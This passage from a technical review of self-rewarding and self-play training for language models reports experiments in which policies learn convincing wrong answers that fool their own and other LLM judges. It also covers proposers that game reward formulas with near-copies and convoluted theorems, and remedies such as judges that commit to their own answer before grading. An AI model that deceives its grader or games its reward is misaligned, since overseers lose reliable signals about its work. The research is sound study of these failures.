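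The largest gaps come from an artificial setting. Zhou turned off the models' reasoning and told them to return only a final answer and a brief trace, to keep accuracy low on easy problems. The 73.5-point gap therefore doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary training. The models were also small, and the main training experiments used only grade-school mathematics.

But low accuracy also occurs naturally when tasks are hard. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with reasoning on, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and grade them itself. With one program per problem, the share that the judge passed was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden unit tests. When the judge chose its favourite of the 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. The experiment involved no training, so selecting for the judge's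 approval is enough to widen the gap.

GRPO gets its strongest signal from milestones that the policy reaches about half the time, but a judge can overstate the success rate on these milestones by up to 50 percentage points.

The failure doesn't always occur, even when there is room for it. In a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was weaker in a Llama model that started out as a stricter judge.

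### Panels of judges

A different model might detect when a policy has learned to exploit its own judge. Zhou had several models grade wrong answers that the same policy gave before and after self-play.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
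| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen model all accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, although the policy had never trained against them. Even the unanimous panel accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect, and the panel's average over three runs was 65 per cent.

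Zhou explains this with a model in which all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. In an example with invented numbers, half of all wrong answers look convincing. Each of three judges accepts a convincing wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and an unconvincing one 10 per cent of the time, so each accepts half of the wrong answers overall. Because the judges tend to fail on the same answers, all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or about 36.5 per cent, of wrong answers, compared with 12.5 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. If training then makes every wrong answer look convincing, all three accept 72.9 per cent of them.

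The measurements are consistent with this explanation. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward didn't change the policy's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

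### Answering before grading

The judge in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, could on its own solve 93 per cent of the problems it graded wrongly, but it tended to accept whatever answer it was shown. Even when told to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers.

The solution was to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to let it accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2 per cent, even though the policy's answer was in view the whole time. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of correct answers.

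Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the policy gives a convincing argument for 24. An ordinary judge can accept 24 if it finds the argument plausible, but a judge that commits to an answer first can accept 24 only if it reached 24 itself. If its answer doesn't depend on the policy's, its chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most its chance of getting the problem wrong, which here is 7 per cent. The 71.9 per cent figure is far above that limit, so a judge that is only told to work independently can't be doing so.

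Having the judge commit to its own answer first also worked as a training reward. In three short runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This grading prevented the policy from becoming more deceptive, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The judge had an unusual advantage in this experiment because it could reason through the easy problems, while the policy had to answer them without reasoning and was right about 20 per cent of the time. When the task is hard for both, the judge's own answers are a poor guide. On the coding problems, solving the problem first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Some of the benefit may also come from extra computation. In the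 Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, or pieces of text, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had reasoning turned on.

The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out open-ended milestones such as writing a test that reproduces a bug. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a rubric or an executable test beforehand, but has not tried this.

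### When the judge changes too

Zhou's measurements show that answers can become more deceptive even when the judge is frozen. In a full self-rewarding loop, training also changes the judge, because both roles use the same parameters. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm this adds.

The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on prompts about safety, general knowledge and logic, and used GPT-5 as the reference judge. GPT-5's judgments don't prove that an answer is correct, but they aren't affected by the training of the other models. On the safety prompts, self-rewarding improved the stronger models. Over three rounds, the answer quality of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. The answer quality of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6 to 45.4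 per cent, although no one had interfered with its training.

To find out how accurate the grades have to be, the researchers reversed a controlled share of Llama-3.1-8B's own grades. The model improved when its grades agreed with GPT-5's at least 84.8 per cent of the time. At 80.6 per cent agreement, quality hardly changed over three rounds, and at 72.1 per cent it fell by 13.3 points. The threshold was different for the smaller Llama model, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for other models.

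A second version of the experiment used the same corrupted grades for the first update but froze the judge. At 72.1 per cent agreement, quality fell by a further 0.1 points between the first and third rounds with the frozen judge, and by 12.8 points when the judge kept changing. At 17 per cent agreement, it fell by a further 6.0 points with the frozen judge and 48.8 with the changing one. Most of the later damage therefore came from the feedback loop, in which bad grades made the judge worse and it then gave more bad grades.

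Zhu and colleagues prove that a single step of this can happen. An update that improves answers also improves grading if it moves the model in a direction that helps both, but if bad grades turn the update against the direction that improves grading, the model gets worse at grading. They leave open whether the same argument can predict a collapse over many rounds.

Their defence limits how much each update can change the judge. Before a round, it uses 16 fixed questions and answers to calculate which parameter changes would alter the model's verdicts on them. It then halves the part of each training update that would make those changes. Without interference, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's final quality from 45.4 to 84.4 per cent, still below its starting point. The stronger models ended within 0.3 points of their results under ordinary self-rewarding.

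The choice of training questions also mattered. When the researchers started training with the questions on which the model's grades disagreed most with GPT-5's, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 39.9 per cent. This was a deliberate attack, but a policy that chose its own questions and graded its own answers would be rewarded for favouring questions on which it grades itself too generously.

A frozen judge can produce good results. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. The method then calculates how much each token of the answer contributed to the verdict and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly.

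A policy with 1.5 billion parameters performed almost as well when it served as its own judge as when a 30-billion-parameter model judged it. The scores were 44.5 and 45.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and differed by 0.8 points or less on three other tests. A larger external model graded all the final answers.

This supports a weaker claim than "a model can grade itself as it learns", because the policy couldn't change the judge during training or the rubrics, which came with the datasets. The final graders also used the datasets' rubrics. If those rubrics left out something important, as in the rubric experiment where trained answers became less precise and concise, the scores from the judge and the final graders might not have reflected it.

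### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical case for self-grading. Their model doesn't give a grade out of five. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to it, log π(*y* | *x*), so training reinforces answers that the model already considers likely. After *T* rounds with *n* training examples each, they bound $F_T$, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its own most probable answer a probability of at most 1 − δ:

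$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and δ sets how much confidence counts as enough. The number κ₀ is large if the starting model is unsure of its top answers. The number *c* is the lowest probability the model gives to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest log-probability lead of the top answer over the next best. The theorem assumes that *c* and γ stay above zero throughout training and that the family of models contains the ideal solution to each round's training problem.

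Fu and colleagues emphasise that $B_T$, the term that depends on the starting model, shrinks exponentially with more rounds. They interpret this as self-rewarding overcoming a poor start, and also show that a single round from such a start can fail badly. But *c* includes the starting model's confidence, so by definition √κ₀ can't be larger than 1/√*c*. Extra rounds can therefore reduce $A + B_T$ by at most half.

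A more basic limit is that the bound concerns the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent probability to 24 and 40 per cent to 18, and 18 is correct. Training that rewards likely answers moves the model towards 24, which is success by the theorem's definition. The theorem explains how self-rewarding can make a model consistent, and why this helps if the model's most probable answers are usually right, but it doesn't rule out the failure that Zhou measured.

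### Grades that depend less on one model

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the answer a model gives most often is wrong. They mostly study rewards based on agreement among a model's rollouts, but include judges in some comparisons. They measure how far these rewards are from the correct ones, how closely the rewards follow the policy's confidence, and whether the errors mainly reward wrong answers or withhold reward from correct ones.

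In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, the researchers varied how much of each flaw the rewards contained. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Both weaken the push towards correct answers, but rewarding wrong answers also pushes the policy towards them. In training with real self-generated rewards, errors accumulated and increasingly favoured wrong answers. Rewards from a judge were less correlated with the policy's confidence overall, but could still follow it closely on wrong answers.

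Their remedy trains several policies together and compares their answers. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and each of three policies makes ten attempts. The first answers 24 eight times and 18 once, the second answers 18 seven times and 24 once, and the third answers 18 six times and 24 twice. Using only the first policy's answers would reward 24, but across all three policies, 18 averages 47 per cent of answers and 24 averages 37 per cent. The method rewards the leading answer more strongly when the group is confident, and otherwise gives each answer partial credit according to its share. It also uses disagreement between the policies to choose which rollouts to train on. At the end, it merges the policies into one model.

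This improved results by 6.2 per cent over the best method that used a single policy's own rewards, and came within 3.6 per cent of training with correct answers. Zhou's panels failed, but their members graded an answer they were shown. Tan and colleagues' policies each solve the problem first, much like a judge that commits to its own answer. A group can still agree on a mistake, particularly if its members started from similar models.

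Another way to keep a judge accurate is to train it on something other than its own opinion. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Principled Critique Tuning, in which a model writes principles and critiques for each task and a reward computed by fixed rules trains its judgments. The survey also reports that Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses explicit criteria for success and tool use, both to create training data and to optimise the policy. Explicit criteria make grades easier to inspect, but they don't ensure the grader applies them strictly.

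When an agent grades itself, also rewarding the task's outcome can limit the effect of those grades. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent commits to a strategy and judges which of its steps were problematic, and these judgments add a small reward to the one for completing the task. The accuracy of the judgments, as assessed by GPT-5.5 as an independent judge, rose from 72.6 to 90.1 per cent over the first 50 training steps. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to check 200 rollouts each from ALFWorld and WebShop for cases where the agent only appeared to follow its strategy, and concluded that the self-judgments were reliable in practice.

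In the earlier WebShop experiment, by contrast, an agent's self-ratings could outweigh the reward for completing the task, and the agent succeeded less often. However, the reliability figures for *StraTA* depend on another language model's judgments, and Zhou found that such a model can accept the same convincing mistakes as the policy's own judge.

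## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and CompassPlay: a model writes the tasks it trains on

Self-rewarding models grade their own answers to questions that someone else chooses. In 2025, several groups went further and let a language model write the tasks it trains on. To discourage easy tasks, these methods reward the proposer, which writes the tasks, separately from the solver. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed, and is zero for a task that the solver always solves.

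The answers used for training can still be wrong, however, and a task can be hard without teaching the solver anything useful.

### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to write and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the program's output. The model writes the program and the input, and a Python executor runs the program on that input to get the output. The same model then sees part of the puzzle and has to work out the rest.

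Suppose the program returns the second-smallest number in a list, the input is [5, 2, 9] and the output is 5. There are three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 5.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that works. Python would accept [1, 5] as well as the original list.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests it on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

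The proposer can't attach a wrong answer to a deduction task, because the right answer is whatever the program returns. Before accepting a task, the executor also checks that the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt for a new task included some of the model's past tasks and an instruction to write a different one.

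If *s* is the solve rate, the reward for proposing a valid task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent on tests of coding and mathematics. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was a program.

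The proposer's reward accounts for only a small part of such gains. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general version of the same model, where training raised the score from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and prompted the model for tasks, the score still reached 45.4. Showing the proposer its past tasks mattered more, since the score was 43.8 without them.

### R-Zero: a majority vote supplies the answers

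A Python executor can't check the answer to a mathematics question written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dealt with this by using the solver's most common answer as the correct one. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the question's label. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

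$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. Huang and colleagues chose this point because the Solver's reward varies most there, which gives GRPO the strongest learning signal.

A Challenger could collect this reward repeatedly by rewording one good question. R-Zero therefore groups similar questions and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies of one another, the reward for each of them drops by 0.25. Without this penalty, the trained Solver's average math score was 45.8 instead of 49.1.

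After each round of Challenger training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and R-Zero keeps the questions on which three to seven of the answers agree. The most common answer becomes the label, even though the Challenger's prompt also asks for an answer. The Solver then trains on these questions and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. Unlike Alice, who had to reach a goal before setting it for Bob, the Challenger never has to show that its question can be answered.

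### The two rewards at three solve rates

A proposer that set the three milestones from the bug-fixing example as tasks for a solver would earn the following rewards, before any penalties.

| Milestone | Solve rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pass hidden tests | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

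Neither formula rewards opening the file, which was the best choice in the original example. The two formulas give different rewards for the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but it is largest for a task the solver almost never solves.

Random variation reduces this preference for very hard tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026), a later method that builds on Absolute Zero, estimates the solve rate from eight attempts. A task with a true solve rate of 0.1 fails all eight about 43 per cent of the time, and then the proposer earns nothing. If *p* is the true solve rate, the expected reward is

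$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The formula gives 0.47 for the hidden tests and 0.50 for the reproducing test. Its maximum is 0.65, at a solve rate of about 0.26, so with eight attempts it gives higher values to fairly hard tasks than to nearly impossible ones.

R-Zero's $\hat{p}$ measures agreement among the Solver's ten answers instead of correctness. A value of 0.1 means that all ten answers were different. A question can earn the full reward if five of the answers match, even if it has no correct answer or all five make the same mistake.

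### Labels that become less accurate

R-Zero raised the average score on seven mathematics tests of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 per cent to 49.1 or 49.9 per cent (the paper's tables differ). With an untrained Challenger, the average rose only to 45.0 per cent.

Meanwhile, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues compared them with answers from GPT-4o and, in a second analysis, Gemini. They also trained a version in which one model played both roles.

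| Round | Correct labels, GPT-4o as reference | Correct labels, Gemini as reference | Correct labels with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The Challenger's reward contributes to this decline because it leads the Challenger to write questions the Solver is unsure about, where a vote is least reliable. Even by the more favourable measure, 37 per cent of the labels in the third round were wrong, and the Solver earned reward for repeating those errors.

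The 4-billion-parameter Solver improved for three rounds, then fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause. The smaller model started to decline when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, while the larger one was still improving at 48.8 per cent. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may give less varied answers or amplify its biases. But the comparison doesn't rule out wrong labels as the cause, since models may differ in how many wrong labels it takes to make them worse, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

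R-Zero worked better with separate models for writing and solving questions. When one model did both, its score peaked at 47.3 after one round and had fallen to 43.9 by the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its reference answers come from Python, so an overconfident solver can't corrupt them.

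*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) is a variant of this approach. According to *LongZero* (2026), its proposer and solver start from a single prompt that names a topic. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists this method with Absolute Zero and R-Zero among those that reward proposed problems based only on the solver's pass rate.

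### Does the difficulty drift?

If proposers found a way around these rewards, their tasks might still become easier over time. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) claims, based on earlier work, that proposers increasingly generate tasks the solver has already mastered, which produces high pass rates and little learning. The paper's own chart shows a model's scores levelling off after about three rounds of training on its own labels, but doesn't show whether the tasks became easier.

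R-Zero's measurements suggest the opposite. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and tested several versions of the Solver on them, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The Solver from the end of the first round answered 59 per cent of the first round's questions correctly but only 47 per cent of the third round's, which shows that the questions had become harder.

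The difficulty of the questions also kept pace with the Solver. In each round, the Challenger trains against the Solver from the round before. Those Solvers answered 48, 53 and 45 per cent of the new questions correctly, close to the reward's target of 50 per cent. This is partly due to the filter, which removes questions with very high or very low agreement. With 200 questions per round, the differences between the three figures could be due to chance.

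When a proposer doesn't learn, its tasks do become too easy. Bailey and colleagues trained a solver on problems from a frozen proposer and found that fewer and fewer of the problems were suitable for training as the solver improved. The high pass rates that Yu and colleagues warn about could arise in the same way.

A solve-rate reward can also stop working when the solver's attempts become too similar. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with an objective called CISPO, which compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does, and its attempts at a problem became nearly identical. The solver then solved most problems either every time or never. Both outcomes give the proposer a reward of 0, so the proposer stopped learning, and self-play did no better than training without it. A different objective, which reinforced only correct solutions to problems with a solve rate of at most one half,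 kept the attempts varied enough for the proposer to learn.

### Hard problems that teach nothing useful

A task can have a suitable solve rate without being useful. For example, asking a model to guess whether a file has an odd number of characters would earn R-Zero's maximum reward.

Bailey and colleagues studied this problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's compiler checks every step and accepts a proof only if it is complete. This prevents the decline in label accuracy seen in R-Zero, since a proof can't pass just because the solver often produces it. The proposer also doesn't have to supply an answer or a test, because the theorem itself defines what counts as a proof. But the compiler can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

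The researchers wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. In each round, the proposer writes an easier, related theorem for every target that the solver hasn't yet proved. The solver then makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer gets a larger reward for harder theorems, but it gets no reward for theorems that the solver never proves or that are among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch.

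With only this reward, the proposer began to write long, convoluted theorems. Eventually, over 80 per cent of them had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement such as "*x* is greater than 2, or *x* is negative, or *x* squared is 9" is true if any one part is true, so a proposer can keep adding parts without making it false. Each addition may still make the proof harder to find, which would explain why the reward encouraged them. The solver got more problems that it could sometimes prove, but it later proved fewer of the targets.

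The remedy was to add a third role, the Guide, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. It scores each new theorem from 0 to 1 on how closely it relates to its target and how cleanly it is written. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. For example, a convoluted theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.75. If the Guide scores it 0.2, the proposer earns 0.15. A clean theorem that the solver proves in half its attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.5. If the Guide scores it 0.9, the proposer earns 0.45.

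Bailey and colleagues compared this method with three simpler versions. They also fitted curves to the results to estimate what share of the targets some versions would eventually prove.

| Version | Does the proposer see an unproved target? | Proposer's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | No | Difficulty | No better than training on the targets alone |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | None | Better than training on the targets alone |
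| No Guide | Yes | Difficulty | Better still, with an estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Full method | Yes | Difficulty × Guide score | Best, with an estimated limit of 67.1% |

The version with the fixed prompt is the closest to Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Its proposer produced many difficult theorems, which the researchers describe as completely useless for proving more targets. Showing the proposer a target made the largest difference. The Guide added only 1.6 percentage points to the estimated limit, and the estimate moved by 1.1 points when the researchers dropped half of the data at random. However, the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

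After 6.3 million generated attempts, the model trained with the full method had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove with four attempts at each. The smaller model had trained on these theorems for many rounds, so the result doesn't show that it had become the better prover in general.

The Guide is a language-model judge, and Zhou's experiments showed that a policy can learn to deceive even a frozen judge. The Guide's scores stayed high during training, but this doesn't rule out deception, since a deceived Guide would also give high scores. Better evidence against deception is that the proposer's conclusions stayed about as long as the targets' and used "or" about as often. Deception would also do less harm here than in a self-rewarding loop. The solver could waste time on useless theorems, but Lean would still reject false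 proofs.

The researchers also helped decide what the Guide should reject, by inspecting the problems from a long trial run and rewriting the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. A proposer in another subject might develop flaws that these instructions don't cover. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns during training which proposed problems led to proofs of their targets.

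In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) score problems with a formula instead of a judge's opinion. Their model writes planning problems, such as scheduling or allocating resources, together with a mathematical formulation and code. Separate optimisation software solves the formulation to get the correct answer. The model gets no reward for an invalid problem. For a valid one, the reward is higher if the model's code gets the right answer and if the problem has a rich structure, for example constraints that share variables and can't be handled separately. Duplicated parts lower the reward.

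To keep this measure matched to the solver's ability, the method updates its target using recent problems of medium difficulty. In the researchers' comparison, the structural reward worked better than one based on the solve rate. But the formula relies on human judgment about what makes a planning problem informative, and each new subject would need a new formula.

### Rewarding the proposer for what the solver learns

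A more direct approach is to train the solver on the proposed tasks and measure whether it improves at something that matters. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of this kind, called SOAR. As *CompassPlay* describes it, SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests the copy on a set of reference problems and then discards the changes. If $X_k$ is the group, θ the solver's parameters, $\theta'_k$ the copy's parameters after training and $Q_R$ the reference set, every problem in the group earns

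$$R(X_k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta'_k, Q_R) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta, Q_R)$$

If the solver gets 10 per cent of the reference problems right before training and 14 per cent afterwards, each problem in the group receives a reward of 0.04. Convoluted problems receive no reward when practising them doesn't improve that score, even if their solve rate is suitable.

This takes a lot of compute. No public code for SOAR was available, so CompassPlay used its own version, with four groups of 64 problems per step. It trained a copy of the model on each group four times to reduce noise, so each step of the main training required 16 smaller training runs. The reward is also imprecise, because a useless problem earns as much as the best problem in its group.

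### CompassPlay's gradient-alignment reward

*CompassPlay* estimates how much a task would help without training a copy. It uses the gradients of the solver's loss, which is higher when the solver assigns a lower probability to a correct solution. The gradients show how a small change in each of the solver's parameters would change the loss. If a small parameter update that reduces the loss on a proposed task also reduces it on the reference problems, practising the task should help with those problems.

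For each proposed task, the method works as follows:

1. The solver attempts the task eight times. The task is eligible for the reward only if some attempts succeed and others fail.
2. The method takes a verified solution to the task and calculates the gradient *g* of the solver's loss on it.
3. It calculates the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of the solver's loss on known solutions to the reference problems. All tasks in the same round can share this gradient.
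4. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1.

The justification is a standard approximation. If training on the task moves the parameters by a small step of size η, the reference loss $L_{\text{ref}}$ falls by

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta \, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. The inner product grows with the length of *g*, so a proposer could raise it by writing tasks with large gradients that point in a less useful direction. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine and prevents this:

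$$r_{\cos} = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

In a simplified example, a solver has two parameters and the reference gradient is (3, 4). Three tasks each have a solve rate of one half, so Absolute Zero would give each a reward of 0.5.

| Task's gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 50 | 1.0 |
| (30, 0) | 90 | 0.6 |
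| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |

The first task's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the reference problems. The second task has the largest inner product only because its gradient is long. The third is like guessing whether a file has an odd number of characters, because practising it wouldn't improve the solver on the reference problems at all.

The researchers tested the reward in Absolute Zero's coding setup with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. As a reference, they used 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. They ran each of the two methods that train the proposer three times, and did one more run that trained only the solver.

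| Method | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Only the solver trained | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher than Absolute Zero in coding, a large gain compared with the variation between runs. Its 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less certain, because its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. CompassPlay also had 32 mathematics problems to guide it, whereas Absolute Zero had none. Absolute Zero's reward did no better in mathematics than training only the solver, which again suggests that adjusting task difficulty contributes little.

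CompassPlay's extra calculations increased the time per training step from 163 to 222 seconds. When both methods used 69 GPU-hours, it led Absolute Zero by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours it was behind in both.

CompassPlay used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps, while the researchers' version of SOAR used 109 for only 20. Their SOAR model finished at 42.2 per cent in coding and 33.2 per cent in mathematics, below its scores before training. They ran it only once and departed from the original method in five ways, so the result is weak evidence about how well SOAR works. SOAR's compute use is easier to judge, because the method involves repeatedly training copies of the model.

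### A proposer that copies the reference

CompassPlay also tested its reward in Lean, on the same 3,323 targets that Bailey and colleagues used. Here the proposer had to write a new theorem after seeing one that the solver had already proved. The solver's proof of the old theorem provided the reference gradient.

The proposer learned to copy the theorem it was given. A copy has almost the same proof as the original, so the two gradients point in almost the same direction and the reward is close to its maximum. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems were near-copies. In a closer check at round 39, 77.5 per cent were identical to the original apart from names and spacing. With a reward for difficulty alone, fewer than 1 per cent were near-copies by round 40.

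This is a clear case of self-set tasks becoming trivial, even though Lean verified every proof and each rewarded task was one the solver sometimes failed. The proposer earned its reward without giving the solver anything new to learn. In Bailey and colleagues' method, the proposer is also given a theorem, but one the solver can't yet prove. Copying it would probably earn nothing, because the solver would fail at the copy too.

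The fix multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor, equal to 1 minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the old one. If the cosine is 0.9 and the overlap is 0.95, the reward is 0.045. Near-copies then stayed below 0.5 per cent from round 60 to the end of training. Between rounds 15 and 115, a proposer rewarded only for novelty led the solver to prove 7.9 fewer targets on average than one rewarded for difficulty, while the combined reward led to 13.6 more.

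With the combined reward, the solver proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, which saved 40 per cent of the computing time. By round 150 the lead was small, at 2,031 targets to 2,010, and the researchers ran each method only once.

### Where the reference tasks come from

Rewarding the proposer for what the solver learns requires deciding what the solver should learn. In the coding experiments, CompassPlay and SOAR both took their reference problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems written by people. In Lean, CompassPlay needed no outside proofs because the solver supplied its own, but the theorems it had proved still came from the researchers' list of targets. These methods therefore lose part of Absolute Zero's appeal, which was that it needed no outside tasks.

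The reference set is also a small sample of what the researchers want, so the proposer may learn to favour whatever helps with that sample. Thirty-two mathematics problems can't represent every kind of reasoning. For the bug-fixing agent, a suitable reference set would contain real bugs with known fixes, varied enough to represent the agent's future work and kept out of the proposer's prompts.

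## An experiment that removes the task filter from self-play

CompassPlay and SOAR try to improve the proposer's reward. Absolute Zero also relies on a simpler safeguard, a Python check on each task before it enters training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues (2026) removed this filter, which they call a gate, and separately varied the rewards. On Python tasks, whether training worked depended on the gate, and the choice of reward made little difference.

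### Two rewards and a gate

The proposer writes short Python programs, and the solver predicts what each one prints. Both start from Qwen3-4B-Base, which R-Zero also used, and train with GRPO in groups of 16 rollouts. The experiment has three switches:

- **The proposer's reward** depends on how difficult its tasks are, which the method estimates from eight trial attempts by the solver. It can judge those attempts against the program's real output or by how well they agree with one another.
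- **The solver's reward** can likewise depend on the real output or on agreement.
- **The gate** can be on or off. When it is on, each program runs twice in isolation, with a limit of 10 seconds, and enters the training pool only if it finishes without an error and prints the same thing both times.

A program that adds up a fixed list of numbers passes the gate, while one that divides by zero or prints a random number fails. The gate doesn't give the solver the right answer, so a run with the gate on and both rewards based on agreement uses Python only to decide which tasks to admit.

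Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language to rule out explanations specific to Python. Its expressions combine two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, using operators from a set of 15. For example, MAX(ADD(*x*, *y*), NEG(*x*)) gives −2 when *x* is 2 and *y* is −5. The model can't have seen the language before, and an expression that works on a given input has exactly one answer. The gate here accepts an expression only if it returns a number for all 25 combinations of *x* and *y* from −2 to 2, so it rejects DIV(*x*, *y*), which fails when *y* is 0.

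### The agreement reward

An agreement reward pays the solver for giving the same answer as its other attempts. If $a_1, \ldots, a_G$ are the final answers in a group of *G* rollouts and $\hat a$ is the most frequent one, the majority version is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

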